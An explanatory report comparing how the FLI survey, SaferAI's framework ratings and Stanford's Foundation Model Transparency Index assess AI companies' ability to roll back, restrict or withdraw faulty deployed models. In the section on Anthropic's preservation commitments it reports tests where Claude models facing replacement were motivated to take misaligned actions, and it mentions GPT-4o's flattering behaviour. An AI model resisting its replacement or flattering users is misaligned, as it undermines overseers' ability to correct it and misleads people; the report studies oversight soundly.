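Z.ai's answers changed in the opposite direction. In Summer 2025 it ticked every box except the live drill, which it then ticked in both later editions. If the answers are accurate, the company held its first full drill, or at least its first in over a year, in 2025.

OpenAI submitted nearly the same text each time. In Summer 2025, it wrote that it had formal incident response plans and was continuing to work on protocols for AI safety incidents. By Winter 2025, it listed those protocols as part of the formal plans, which may reflect real progress or may just be clearer wording. OpenAI also changed its description of when the GPT-4o rollback happened, from "within the last year" in both 2025 editions to "last year" in 2026.

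Anthropic gave nearly the same answer in two consecutive editions, but the documents it referred to had improved. When it pointed FLI to its published policies in Winter 2025, FLI's staff recorded finding no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents. By the next edition, Anthropic had published the Incident Commander procedure, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. References to documents are inconvenient for graders, but they let anyone check what a company has committed to and when.

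### What a ticked box proves

A tick shows that someone at the company was willing to make a public claim. FLI told companies in advance that it planned to publish every answer, so a false tick carries some risk. For example, an employee who knows that no drill took place could tell a journalist. But FLI did not require documents to support a tick.

Another of Z.ai's answers gives a reason for caution. In Summer 2025, the company ticked a box saying it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. In the same report, FLI urged it to publish the framework it had promised at an international summit in Seoul. A year later, Z.ai told FLI it had not yet published one. The earlier answer may have been an honest misunderstanding, perhaps about what counted as a framework or as publication, but it shows that a ticked box in this survey can be wrong. Outsiders caught this error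 only because a public framework is easy to look for, and they have no similar way to check whether Z.ai practised a rollback.

Even an accurate tick in the rollback box leaves out a lot. Tarn, the fictional company from earlier, switched its own app to an older model in 40 minutes, while its cloud partner took six hours. Both times are under 12 hours, so Tarn could tick the box if its drill had also included its internal models, but FLI would not learn that some users had waited nine times as long as others. The survey also doesn't specify which model a company must test, so a company could choose one with few users and few products built on it.

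A tested control may also be of little use if executives are slow to use it or restrict too little. Some months after claiming a tested ability to restrict capabilities worldwide, xAI announced its incomplete restriction on Grok's image editing. xAI may have lost the ability by then or never had it. It is also possible that its engineers could have imposed a complete restriction but management preferred a partial one. The tick doesn't help to distinguish these cases because it covers only the company's ability to act, not its willingness.

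### Why a careful company might not tick

A company may leave a box empty because it lacks the capability, or because it meets only some of the several conditions each box combines. To tick the rollback box, a company must be able to replace its model worldwide within 12 hours, have tested this within the past year, and have included internal models in the test. A company that rolls back its public service every month but has never included the research versions its staff use cannot truthfully tick the box, even though it may be better prepared to protect the public than a company that ran one complete test 11 months ago.

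Cloud partners create a similar problem. A developer may know exactly how fast its own servers can switch models but have only a contractual promise that a partner will switch too. In that case, the developer arguably hasn't tested its ability to switch models globally.

Companies' lawyers may also object to specific answers. OpenAI is facing lawsuits over deaths, and the families' lawyers could compare a plain statement about emergency controls with what the company did in their cases. A paragraph about continuing improvement carries less legal risk than ticking a box for a 12-hour limit. This is only a possible motive, since none of the companies has explained why it left boxes empty. The survey's instructions may also have contributed, because FLI asked companies not to include confidential information, and some may regard test results or duty arrangements as confidential.

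This makes counting ticks risky. A company with low standards for what counts as a successful test could tick all five boxes, while a stricter company with better controls could tick none. On a simple count for 2026, Z.ai would have five points and OpenAI zero, although of the two, only OpenAI's answer describes a rollback that outsiders could observe. FLI doesn't count ticks and leaves reviewers to weigh the answers.

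### Evidence FLI could have requested

The easiest improvement would be to split the boxes. FLI could ask separately whether a company has tested a rollback, on what date, on which model and how long it took. It could also ask for separate times for the company's own app and its slowest partner. FLI's staff already separated capabilities from tests when they wrote up Z.ai's answers for the Winter 2025 edition, so the change would mostly mean making the same distinction in the survey.

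FLI could also request records. For a rollback test, a company could supply a log showing when someone gave the order and when the last copy changed. For a drill, the most useful document would be the internal review written afterwards, with sensitive details removed. A review that lists problems and repairs would be more convincing than one that reports complete success. Government contacts are easier to check, because the agency could confirm that the arrangement exists.

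Outside observers would provide stronger evidence. During a scheduled test, they could send the same prompts through the app, the API and a cloud partner, and record when each switched to the older model. An auditor could also phone the duty officer at 3 a.m. on a date the company had not chosen. In 2026, FLI began asking companies about their financial and governance ties to the outside evaluators who test models before release, so that reviewers could judge the evaluators' independence. It could ask the same about anyone who observes a drill.

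Some of this would conflict with FLI's policy of publishing every response. To solve this, companies could show their records to an auditor, who would publish only the dates, times and main failures. A more demanding survey might also get fewer replies, and four of the nine companies already don't respond.

Asking about past corrections would avoid some of these difficulties. FLI could ask each company to list every rollback, capability restriction and withdrawal of the past year, with the times of the first warning, the decision and the completed change. Users would have noticed much of what was listed, so outsiders could check parts of the list against complaints and public announcements. OpenAI has volunteered one such case in all three editions, without giving any of those times.

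## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI grades companies only on what they have written in their safety frameworks. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested a worldwide rollback, but SaferAI would give no credit for this because Z.ai has not published a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies by this method: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the Emirati group G42, the South Korean internet company Naver, and two smaller developers, Cohere and Magic. All twelve had published a framework, fulfilling a promise linked to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Z.ai and Mistral made the same promise but had not published one, so they have no scores.

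The ratings predate the paper. SaferAI published its first set in October 2024 and a set with 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Some scores have changed a good deal since then. A sheet with the same main criteria and weights, published that month by the Future of Life Institute (2025), gave xAI 5% for risk identification, while the paper gives it 22%.

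### From criteria to a percentage

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025. The scheme borrows practices from industries such as aviation, banking and nuclear power. SaferAI regards the criteria as an aspirational benchmark. Low scores are to be expected, since those industries had decades to develop these practices.

The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds possible harms and works out how they could come about. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, and the groups of criteria within it have their own weights.

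| Dimension | Groups and their weights within the dimension |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks 40%, unknown risks 20%, risk modelling 40% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance 35%, putting it into practice 65% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards 50%, continuous monitoring 50% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making 25%, advice and challenge 20%, audit 20%, oversight 20%, culture 10%, transparency 5% |

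A company's score in each dimension is the weighted average of its scores in the groups. The overall score is then:

Overall = ¼ × (identification + analysis and evaluation + treatment + governance)

A criterion's share of the total score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of every level above it. A criterion worth 25% of the decision-making group, for example, is worth 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6% of the total. This rule has a few exceptions, where a company can earn credit by either of two routes. For instance, SaferAI counts either the company's score for having outsiders verify its safeguards or the weighted average of its scores for defining them precisely and proving them sufficient, whichever is higher.

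Scorers choose from seven values:

- 0%: the framework does not mention the item
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the item
- 25%: it addresses the item partially, with sparse details
- 50%: it takes a structured approach but leaves important gaps
- 75%: it gives substantial detail and leaves only minor gaps
- 90%: it is comprehensive and covers unusual cases
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard

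The rating scale has smaller steps at its ends because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish a framework that omits a topic from one that barely mentions it than to tell apart two middling treatments of it. A firm commitment such as "we will" scores higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider".

In the full descriptions of these levels, "implementation appears thorough" at 75% and is exemplary at 100%, but the scorers read only policies and cannot observe implementation. Following these descriptions, Semafor told its readers that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion. A reader could easily take a high score as evidence that a company has carried out its measures, when it shows only that the company has described them well.

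### The overall results

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

| | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
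| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row describes an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve companies' scores on each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could improve a lot by copying each other, especially in governance, where they can also draw on long experience in banking and aviation. But the researchers don't know whether a practice that works at one company would work at another.

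The current text of the paper dates from 2026, but the scores describe older frameworks. Anthropic's score is based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3, which appeared in February 2026 after the assessment had closed, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Meta's score may also be out of date. SaferAI found no mention of loss of control in Meta's framework, but FLI's reviewers credited the company with provisions on loss of control in 2026, so Meta has presumably revised the text.

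### The criteria that concern correction

Five of the 65 criteria deal fairly directly with monitoring a deployed model, responding to incidents, or halting and withdrawing a model. The bottom row of this table is calculated from SaferAI's weights and is not a score SaferAI published.

| Criterion | Share of total | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
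| Policy to put development on hold | 3.3% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | 2.0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Finding new kinds of risk after deployment | 0.6% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Acting on those new risks | 0.6% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 0% |
| Escalation procedures for incidents | 1.6% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| All five, weighted | 8.1% | 43% | 39% | 18% | 44% | 31% |

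The hold policy applies when a company's safeguards fall short of the level its framework requires. Under SaferAI's checklist for this criterion, the company should commit to pausing development, deployment or both until the safeguards are good enough. It should also explain how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable, and describe its process for "de-deployment", SaferAI's word for withdrawal.

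For the monitoring criterion, SaferAI wants developers to justify that safeguards will not fall below the required level "unnoticed". This means monitoring the safeguards continuously and analysing how the monitoring could fail. For models under its stricter safeguards, Anthropic promises to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system is operating within the accepted risk, and to review the system's performance at reasonable intervals. Meta says it will observe deployed models to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Google DeepMind says it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". SaferAI gave all three companies 50% on this criterion.

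The next two criteria cover whether a company looks for unfamiliar risks once a model is in use, and whether it revises its analysis when it finds one. Meta did best because it describes workshops with outside experts and commits to designing new tests for the threats they identify. Its process begins only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, a threshold SaferAI considers too high. These criteria are also only loosely related to whether a company can correct a deployed model. When Tarn's model started recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller, the company needed to notice a fault in one version, which a search for new categories of catastrophe would probably have missed.

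The escalation criterion, which comes closest to incident response, calls for detailed descriptions of what a company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information. Anthropic got 50% for committing to develop procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. xAI also got 50%, because it describes its responses in more detail but leaves itself free to skip any of them. NVIDIA had the highest score of the twelve, 75%, because it promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans.

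No criterion covers rollback. A company that described rollback in its framework might earn credit under escalation, since replacing a faulty model reduces harm, but a company that never mentions it could still get full marks. The criteria also omit time limits, restrictions on single functions, and checks that a change has reached every copy of a model. Withdrawal appears only as one of three items on the hold policy's checklist. If scorers weight those items equally, it is worth about 1% of the total.

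Incident reporting doesn't have its own criterion either. It comes up under escalation and in a looser group of criteria that touch on correction:

| Criterion | Share of total | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts review how the company monitors safeguards | 1.5% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside experts repeat the tests of safeguards | 1.5% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
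| Sharing test results, including telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold | 1.1% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Protocols for go/no-go decisions | 1.6% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Risk culture, including safety drills | 0.8% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 0.4% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Adding all six raises the share concerned with correction to about 15%, but the narrower figure of 8% is the better guide because the six mostly cover other things. The go/no-go protocols are mainly for deciding whether to release a model, and the duty to tell the authorities depends on how capable a model is, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Criteria on safeguards against misuse can reward companies for monitoring users as well as for filters and other measures.

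A board committee that oversees risk is worth 2.5% of the total score, as is a governing body outside the board. Each is worth more than a complete set of incident-handling procedures.

On the five core criteria, the companies rank in a different order than they do overall. Meta and Anthropic are nearly tied, and xAI, the lowest of these five companies overall, scores higher than Google DeepMind. Meta ranks this high because of the two criteria on new risks. Without them, Anthropic would lead with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 44%, Meta with 41%, xAI with 35% and Google DeepMind with 19%. Google DeepMind is last either way because SaferAI found no escalation procedure in its framework and very little about halting. FLI's reviewers similarly complained that they could not tell which body at the company could stop a deployment.

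### One score from start to finish

SaferAI's scorers gave Anthropic 50% for its hold policy, based on the text of its framework. In version 2.2 of the framework, Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards are insufficient, and it mentions withdrawal as a last resort. Its language is weaker for models already in use, where it says it will "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" without specifying how.

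The criterion makes up 20% of the group on putting a risk tolerance into practice, so it contributes 10 points to Anthropic's score for that group. The rest of the group contributes about 19 points, for a total of 29%. That group counts for 65% of its dimension. The other group, on setting a risk tolerance, counts for 35%, and Anthropic has only 7% there:

0.65 × 29% + 0.35 × 7% ≈ 21%

Averaging this with the other three dimensions gives the overall score:

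¼ × (26% + 21% + 41% + 49%) ≈ 34%

Anthropic's hold policy scored 50% on a criterion with a weight of 3.25%, so it contributed about 1.6 percentage points to the company's overall score of 34%. A perfect score on this criterion would have raised the total to about 36%. The policy would probably score lower now that Anthropic has dropped its unilateral pause. If the criterion score fell to 10% and nothing else changed, Anthropic's total would be about 33%, level with OpenAI's.

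Three other companies got 50% for very different texts. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches its critical threshold, but doesn't address withdrawing a model it has already released. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the commitment may lapse once a competitor's model can do the same. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which covers a deployed model but doesn't commit xAI to shutting it down.

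The scores don't show which of these companies has a plan for withdrawing a faulty model. OpenAI's 50% is for a firm promise about what it will do before deployment, while xAI's is for a weak promise about models already deployed.

### How SaferAI assigned the scores

One researcher scored the first three dimensions for every company, and another scored governance. Two more then checked that all the scores were consistent across companies and that the reasons for them were sound. The team discussed and revised scores until disagreements were minimal. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency.

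The two reviewers were therefore checking existing scores. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it gives little information about reliability, since people who can see a score of 50% may be less inclined to give 25% themselves. Having two researchers score the same frameworks separately would have produced a measure of agreement, but Stelling and colleagues report none. They also describe no stage at which companies could comment on their scores.

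Scorers can disagree about the middle of the scale, where the paper acknowledges that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. If a scorer lowered one company's hold policy from 50% to 25%, the company's overall score would fall by only 0.8 points, but its score on the five core criteria would fall by ten. The order of Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI on those criteria could easily change with a different scorer.

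SaferAI makes up for much of this by publishing its reasoning. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, any relevant quotations from the framework, an explanation and, for most, a suggested improvement. The explanations total more than 100,000 words. A company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the sentence it believes the scorers misread. FLI's confidential grades for whole domains don't allow this.

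This openness also lets readers spot mistakes. According to one part of the paper, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with a vague phrase in version 3 of its framework, which lowered its score. The company summary in the appendix still contains praise for involving those councils. The score appears to reflect the newer text, so only the summary seems to be out of date.

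SaferAI also has a potential conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it helped write G42's framework. That framework came third with 24%, which is respectable but not suspiciously high given how well G42's advisers must have known the criteria.

### The case for grading documents alone

SaferAI's first ratings in 2024 considered any public document, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for narrowing the evidence to frameworks. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks, but its framework doesn't mention the practice, so a grader cannot tell whether it continues. Companies also publish very different amounts, so counting every document could favour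 the larger ones, and model reports vary in depth even within one company.

A promise in a framework may also have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The authors accept that detailed commitments expose companies to liability, and they regard this as the purpose of having a framework. But the law could also encourage a cautious company to promise less, which would lower its SaferAI score.

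The method is particularly good at revealing when companies retreat from earlier promises:

- Google DeepMind's framework once listed the sources its monitoring would use, including misuse incidents and continued tests of its safeguards. Version 3 mentions only "post-market monitoring".
- xAI committed in February 2025 to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. Its August version says it "may" do so.
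- OpenAI's first framework included safety drills, which the later one omits.
- Anthropic's original policy had a more detailed escalation procedure than version 2.2.

Each of these changes concerns a step in correcting a deployed model, and each lowered the company's score or kept it from getting a higher one. A survey of present practice alone might miss them all. The authors caution that a company may simplify its public text while improving what it does internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the company explains the change.

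### A promise is not a capability

The weakness of grading documents is that a company may be unable or unwilling to do what it has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, citing xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model report even though its framework promised to share test results. They also concede that they judge only whether a framework describes a process and cannot tell whether the process is good.

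SaferAI gives xAI 50% for escalation and OpenAI 25%. Yet OpenAI rolled back a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, while journalists reported that xAI's restriction on Grok's sexualised images was incomplete. Two episodes are too few to show that the scores are in the wrong order, and neither involved the kind of catastrophe that frameworks address. But a grader who had looked at what the companies did would have struggled to justify giving xAI twice OpenAI's score.

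Grading only one document per company can also leave out relevant promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second framework, which appears to contain its AI Incident Commander procedure. SaferAI graded only the older policy, which it considered more comprehensive, so Anthropic's escalation score of 50% may not reflect the company's most detailed published incident plan.

NVIDIA's 75% reflects its promise to hold regular drills, but SaferAI did not check whether any took place. The authors suggest that companies outside the leading group may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out. These companies have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

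Published frameworks are better evidence for some steps of a correction than for others. A company can give a team lead the authority to shut a model down at night largely by writing the rule down, as in O'Brien and colleagues' example. So when SaferAI finds that Anthropic leaves the "ultimate determination" to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, or that OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, it learns who must be available to make the decision. It learns much less from a promise to monitor a model, which doesn't show whether anyone would notice a fault. Nothing in a framework can show how long it takes to replace a model on a cloud partner's computers.

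SaferAI tries to address this problem by awarding points for independent audits. It says that without them, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong practices but sparse documents from one that ignores its detailed promises. G42 scores 90% on this criterion for committing to annual external audits. Anthropic scores 75% for a review about once a year, but it limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working under that limit could confirm that Anthropic had followed its incident procedure without finding out whether the faulty model was still running.

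## The Foundation Model Transparency Index on versions, deprecation and monitoring

Scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index check only whether information about a company's main model is public. They accept almost anything the company has published about that model, whereas SaferAI's scorers read one kind of document. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which other products are built. The index comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), with partners at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT.

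The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to encourage developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scores 13 companies. It appears to be the latest, since the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) lists no 2026 edition.

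Each edition has 100 indicators worth one point each, with no partial credit. A company earns the point if its disclosure meets the criteria, so a company that accurately describes a poor practice can score higher than one that doesn't disclose a good practice.

### How a company gets its score

In spring 2025, the team asked 23 companies to write a report on their flagship model, covering every indicator. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote the reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. It searched these six companies' websites, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent looked for anything the researchers had missed, but people made all the scoring decisions.

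The remaining ten companies have no score. They include Z.ai, which did not reply, and NVIDIA, which declined. Z.ai ticked every box in FLI's question on emergency response, and NVIDIA has SaferAI's highest score for escalation procedures.

Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The published reports show the basis for the scores. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, OpenAI earns the web crawling point for naming its crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how a website can block it. It gets no point for public datasets because it disclosed nothing about them.

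Companies then had a week to give a first response to their scores, and many followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 19 indicators and gained 9.7 points, which raised the average score from about 31 to 40.7. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could disclose things they had never published before.

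Only a company's own publications count. FLI's staff can show reviewers a newspaper report about a harmful chatbot, but Stanford's scorers would disregard it.

### The indicators closest to correction

Twelve of the 100 indicators bear on correcting a deployed model. This table gives nine of them:

| Indicator | Wording | Companies that earned the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | "Is there a disclosed change log for the model?" | 13 |
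| Versioning protocol | "Is there a disclosed protocol for versioning and deprecation of the model?" | At most 7 |
| Top distribution channels | "Are the top-5 distribution channels for the model disclosed?" | 9 |
| Security incident reporting protocol | "Are major security incidents involving the model disclosed?" | 1 to 9 |
| Misuse incident reporting protocol | "Are misuse incidents involving the model disclosed?" | 1 to 9 |
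| Post-deployment coordination with government | "Does the developer coordinate evaluation with government bodies?" | 1 to 9 |
| Feedback mechanisms | "Does the developer disclose a way to submit user feedback?" The company must also summarise the feedback. | 1 to 9 |
| Enforcement process for the acceptable use policy | "What are the methods used by the developer to enforce the acceptable use policy?" | 1 to 12 |
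| Enforcement frequency for the same policy | "Are statistics on the developer's AUP enforcement disclosed?" | 1 to 12 |

The other three are a public bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws), a process for outsiders to report flaws, and a "safe harbor" policy on legal action against researchers who test a model in good faith.

The ranges in the table come from group scores, because the paper doesn't give a count for every indicator. Seven of the twelve indicators form a group called Post-deployment Monitoring. IBM earned all seven points, Writer six, AI21 Labs and OpenAI five, Amazon and Anthropic four, Google and Mistral three, and Meta two. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Anthropic earned both enforcement points, and Meta earned neither.

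OpenAI scored one point more than Anthropic in the monitoring group, for its bug bounty. Anthropic missed that point because it did not disclose key terms of its own bounty. The two companies have identical scores on the other six monitoring indicators, including both indicators on incidents.

Despite the group's name, none of its seven indicators covers whether a company monitors its own model. Most concern how outsiders can report problems or what the company tells them about incidents. These can help detect faults, since users often notice them first. The government indicator covers only model evaluation, so a company could meet it without arranging to alert the authorities in an emergency.

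The enforcement process indicator comes closer to monitoring. In the 2024 edition, OpenAI described automatic systems that flag suspicious content, human reviewers who check the flags, and investigations of unusual API traffic. It listed warnings, temporary suspensions and bans as its responses. By 2025, OpenAI disclosed much less in the corresponding document for its newer o3 model, mentioning for instance that the model can refuse to generate an image. OpenAI may well have kept the same systems and stopped describing them.

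Under a rule introduced in 2025, a developer that cannot see how people use its model can generally still earn points by saying so and naming the party that holds the information. IBM and Writer, which sell to businesses, both disclosed that they know little about how customers use their models. The rule probably helps explain why Writer got full marks for usage data in a year when no company published detailed usage figures. The admission is useful to the public, but a developer that lacks this information will find it harder to detect faults.

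All 13 companies earned the change log point, even Midjourney and xAI, which tied for last place overall, so the indicator doesn't help to tell companies apart. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, for example, has dated entries on retirements and on updates, such as one to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. A log like this can help outsiders work out when a rollback happened.

The twelve indicators make up 12% of the total score. None of the index's 100 indicators measures whether a company can roll back, restrict or withdraw its model, or how quickly it could do so.

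### New indicators and a lower average

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) warned that future editions might raise the requirements and add new indicators, because most companies already satisfied many of the old ones. The 2025 edition did both, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, adding 55 new ones, and creating the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

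The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index added a group of indicators on monitoring. In the group on acceptable use, it dropped indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and whether users can appeal them, and added one on how often the company enforces its policy. The indicators on versioning and change logs came from an older group on model updates.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and the website as 41. Much of this fall reflects a change in the companies scored:

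| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in that edition | 58 | 40.7 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The five scored only in 2024 | About 63 | Not scored |
| The four new in 2025 | Not scored | 21.5 |

The nine companies scored in both years lost about six points on average, which accounts for roughly a third of the 17-point fall. The rest is due to five fairly open companies leaving the index and four secretive ones joining it.

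Even the six-point loss comes mainly from Mistral, which fell by 37 points, and Meta, which fell by 29. Five of the other seven companies also fell, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, so the seven rose by 1.6 points on average.

It is hard to tell how much of the six points is due to the new indicators. Wan and colleagues mention them as one possible cause, along with changes in how the team gathered reports and in what companies chose to disclose about newer models, but they don't estimate each effect separately. That would require scoring both years' disclosures against the same indicators.

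Some companies clearly became less open. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplies its computing power, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. Mistral's case is less clear, because it wrote its own report for the index in 2024 but left the index team to write it in 2025. Its flagship had also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one.

### What a deprecation policy tells users

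A useful deprecation policy states which versions are current, when an old version will stop working and which model should replace it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers to switch to the recommended replacement as soon as possible and offers help with the move.

Deprecation can make correction easier. A company that retires old models has fewer versions to monitor and repair, and fewer places where a fault can persist. Regular retirements also give the company practice in moving customers between models, and give customers a reason to build software that can switch models.

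Deprecation can also make correction harder. A company can't roll back to a version it has deleted. Users who depend on a version may resist losing it, and a promise of long notice may discourage a company from withdrawing a model suddenly, unless the policy makes an exception for emergencies.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) says some subscribers had also asked for more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model.

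On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. The retirement went ahead, about six months after the first attempt.

The episode shows how users can delay the removal of a model. They might object less if a company withdrew a model because it was dangerous, but they won't always agree about what counts as a fault. Some users who wanted GPT-4o back may have valued a milder form of the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back an update in April 2025.

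The first retirement also offers modest evidence that OpenAI can return an older model to service, which is much of what a rollback requires. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it because customers complained, but the episode doesn't show how fast OpenAI could act on a safety problem.

The second retirement was only partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remain available through the API, so other companies could continue to offer GPT-4o in their own products. This is reasonable for a scheduled retirement, but if OpenAI had removed the model because of a dangerous fault, users could still have encountered that fault in those products.

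OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that organisations with these accounts can switch on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt. This makes it easier to move to a new model, but some users may still have access to an old one after OpenAI removes it from the main menu. To withdraw a faulty model completely, OpenAI would have to end this access as well.

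### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) addresses the problem of model versions disappearing. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic's staff use heavily, even if the company never releases them.

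If Anthropic keeps this promise, it will always have an earlier model to roll back to, but it would first need to find enough computers to run it, since Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. It hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point" but gives no date or procedure.

Anthropic's reasons for the policy include customers who value particular models, researchers who need them for comparisons, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. Rollback is not among the main reasons, but the company also gives a safety reason that bears on correction. In some tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse were motivated to take misaligned actions. A deployed model that behaved this way could interfere with its own withdrawal. The tests used constructed situations, and Anthropic does not claim that this has happened in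 public use.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The company retired it on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The process includes a structured conversation in which Anthropic asks the model for its perspective on being retired. The conversation may help researchers study how models respond to replacement, but it doesn't test how quickly Anthropic could remove a faulty model.

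These commitments probably could not have raised Anthropic's score in the index. Wan and colleagues name six companies that lack a versioning protocol, and Anthropic is not among them, so it had most likely earned that point already. A one-point indicator cannot distinguish a company that preserves every old model from one that announces a retirement date and then deletes the weights.

### Earning the versioning point

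Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, wants to earn the versioning point. It publishes a page that explains how it numbers its models, promises six months' notice before retiring one, and tells customers how to find a replacement. The page would very likely earn the point. Tarn could write it in an afternoon, without testing whether it can switch models or asking its cloud partner how long a switch would take. If version 5 started recommending dangerous doses of a painkiller, Tarn would need to act immediately, and a six-month retirement timetable wouldn't help it do so.

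Alibaba, for example, earned the versioning point for Qwen 3, an open-weight model that it cannot recall. IBM, whose score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, also publishes the weights of its flagship model. The score is good evidence of IBM's openness about its work but not of its ability to withdraw the model.

Amazon's case shows how a company can fail to score the point even if it controls its model well. In 2024, Amazon reported that its Titan models had version numbers and that it would notify customers of new versions and give them time to move. For the 2025 edition, it reported on a newer family, Nova. It said that it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for Nova, but that Bedrock, the Amazon service that hosts the models, assigns each one a lifecycle stage. Wan and colleagues treat this as a step backwards in disclosure.

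Customers need the missing information to know which version they are using and how long it will remain available. But Amazon runs Bedrock itself and hasn't published Nova Premier's weights, so it is in a much better position than Alibaba to stop a faulty version from answering requests. Amazon would score the same zero on the versioning indicator whether its engineers had rehearsed this many times or never.

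## AI Lab Watch, the Berkeley assessment and a proposed grading rubric

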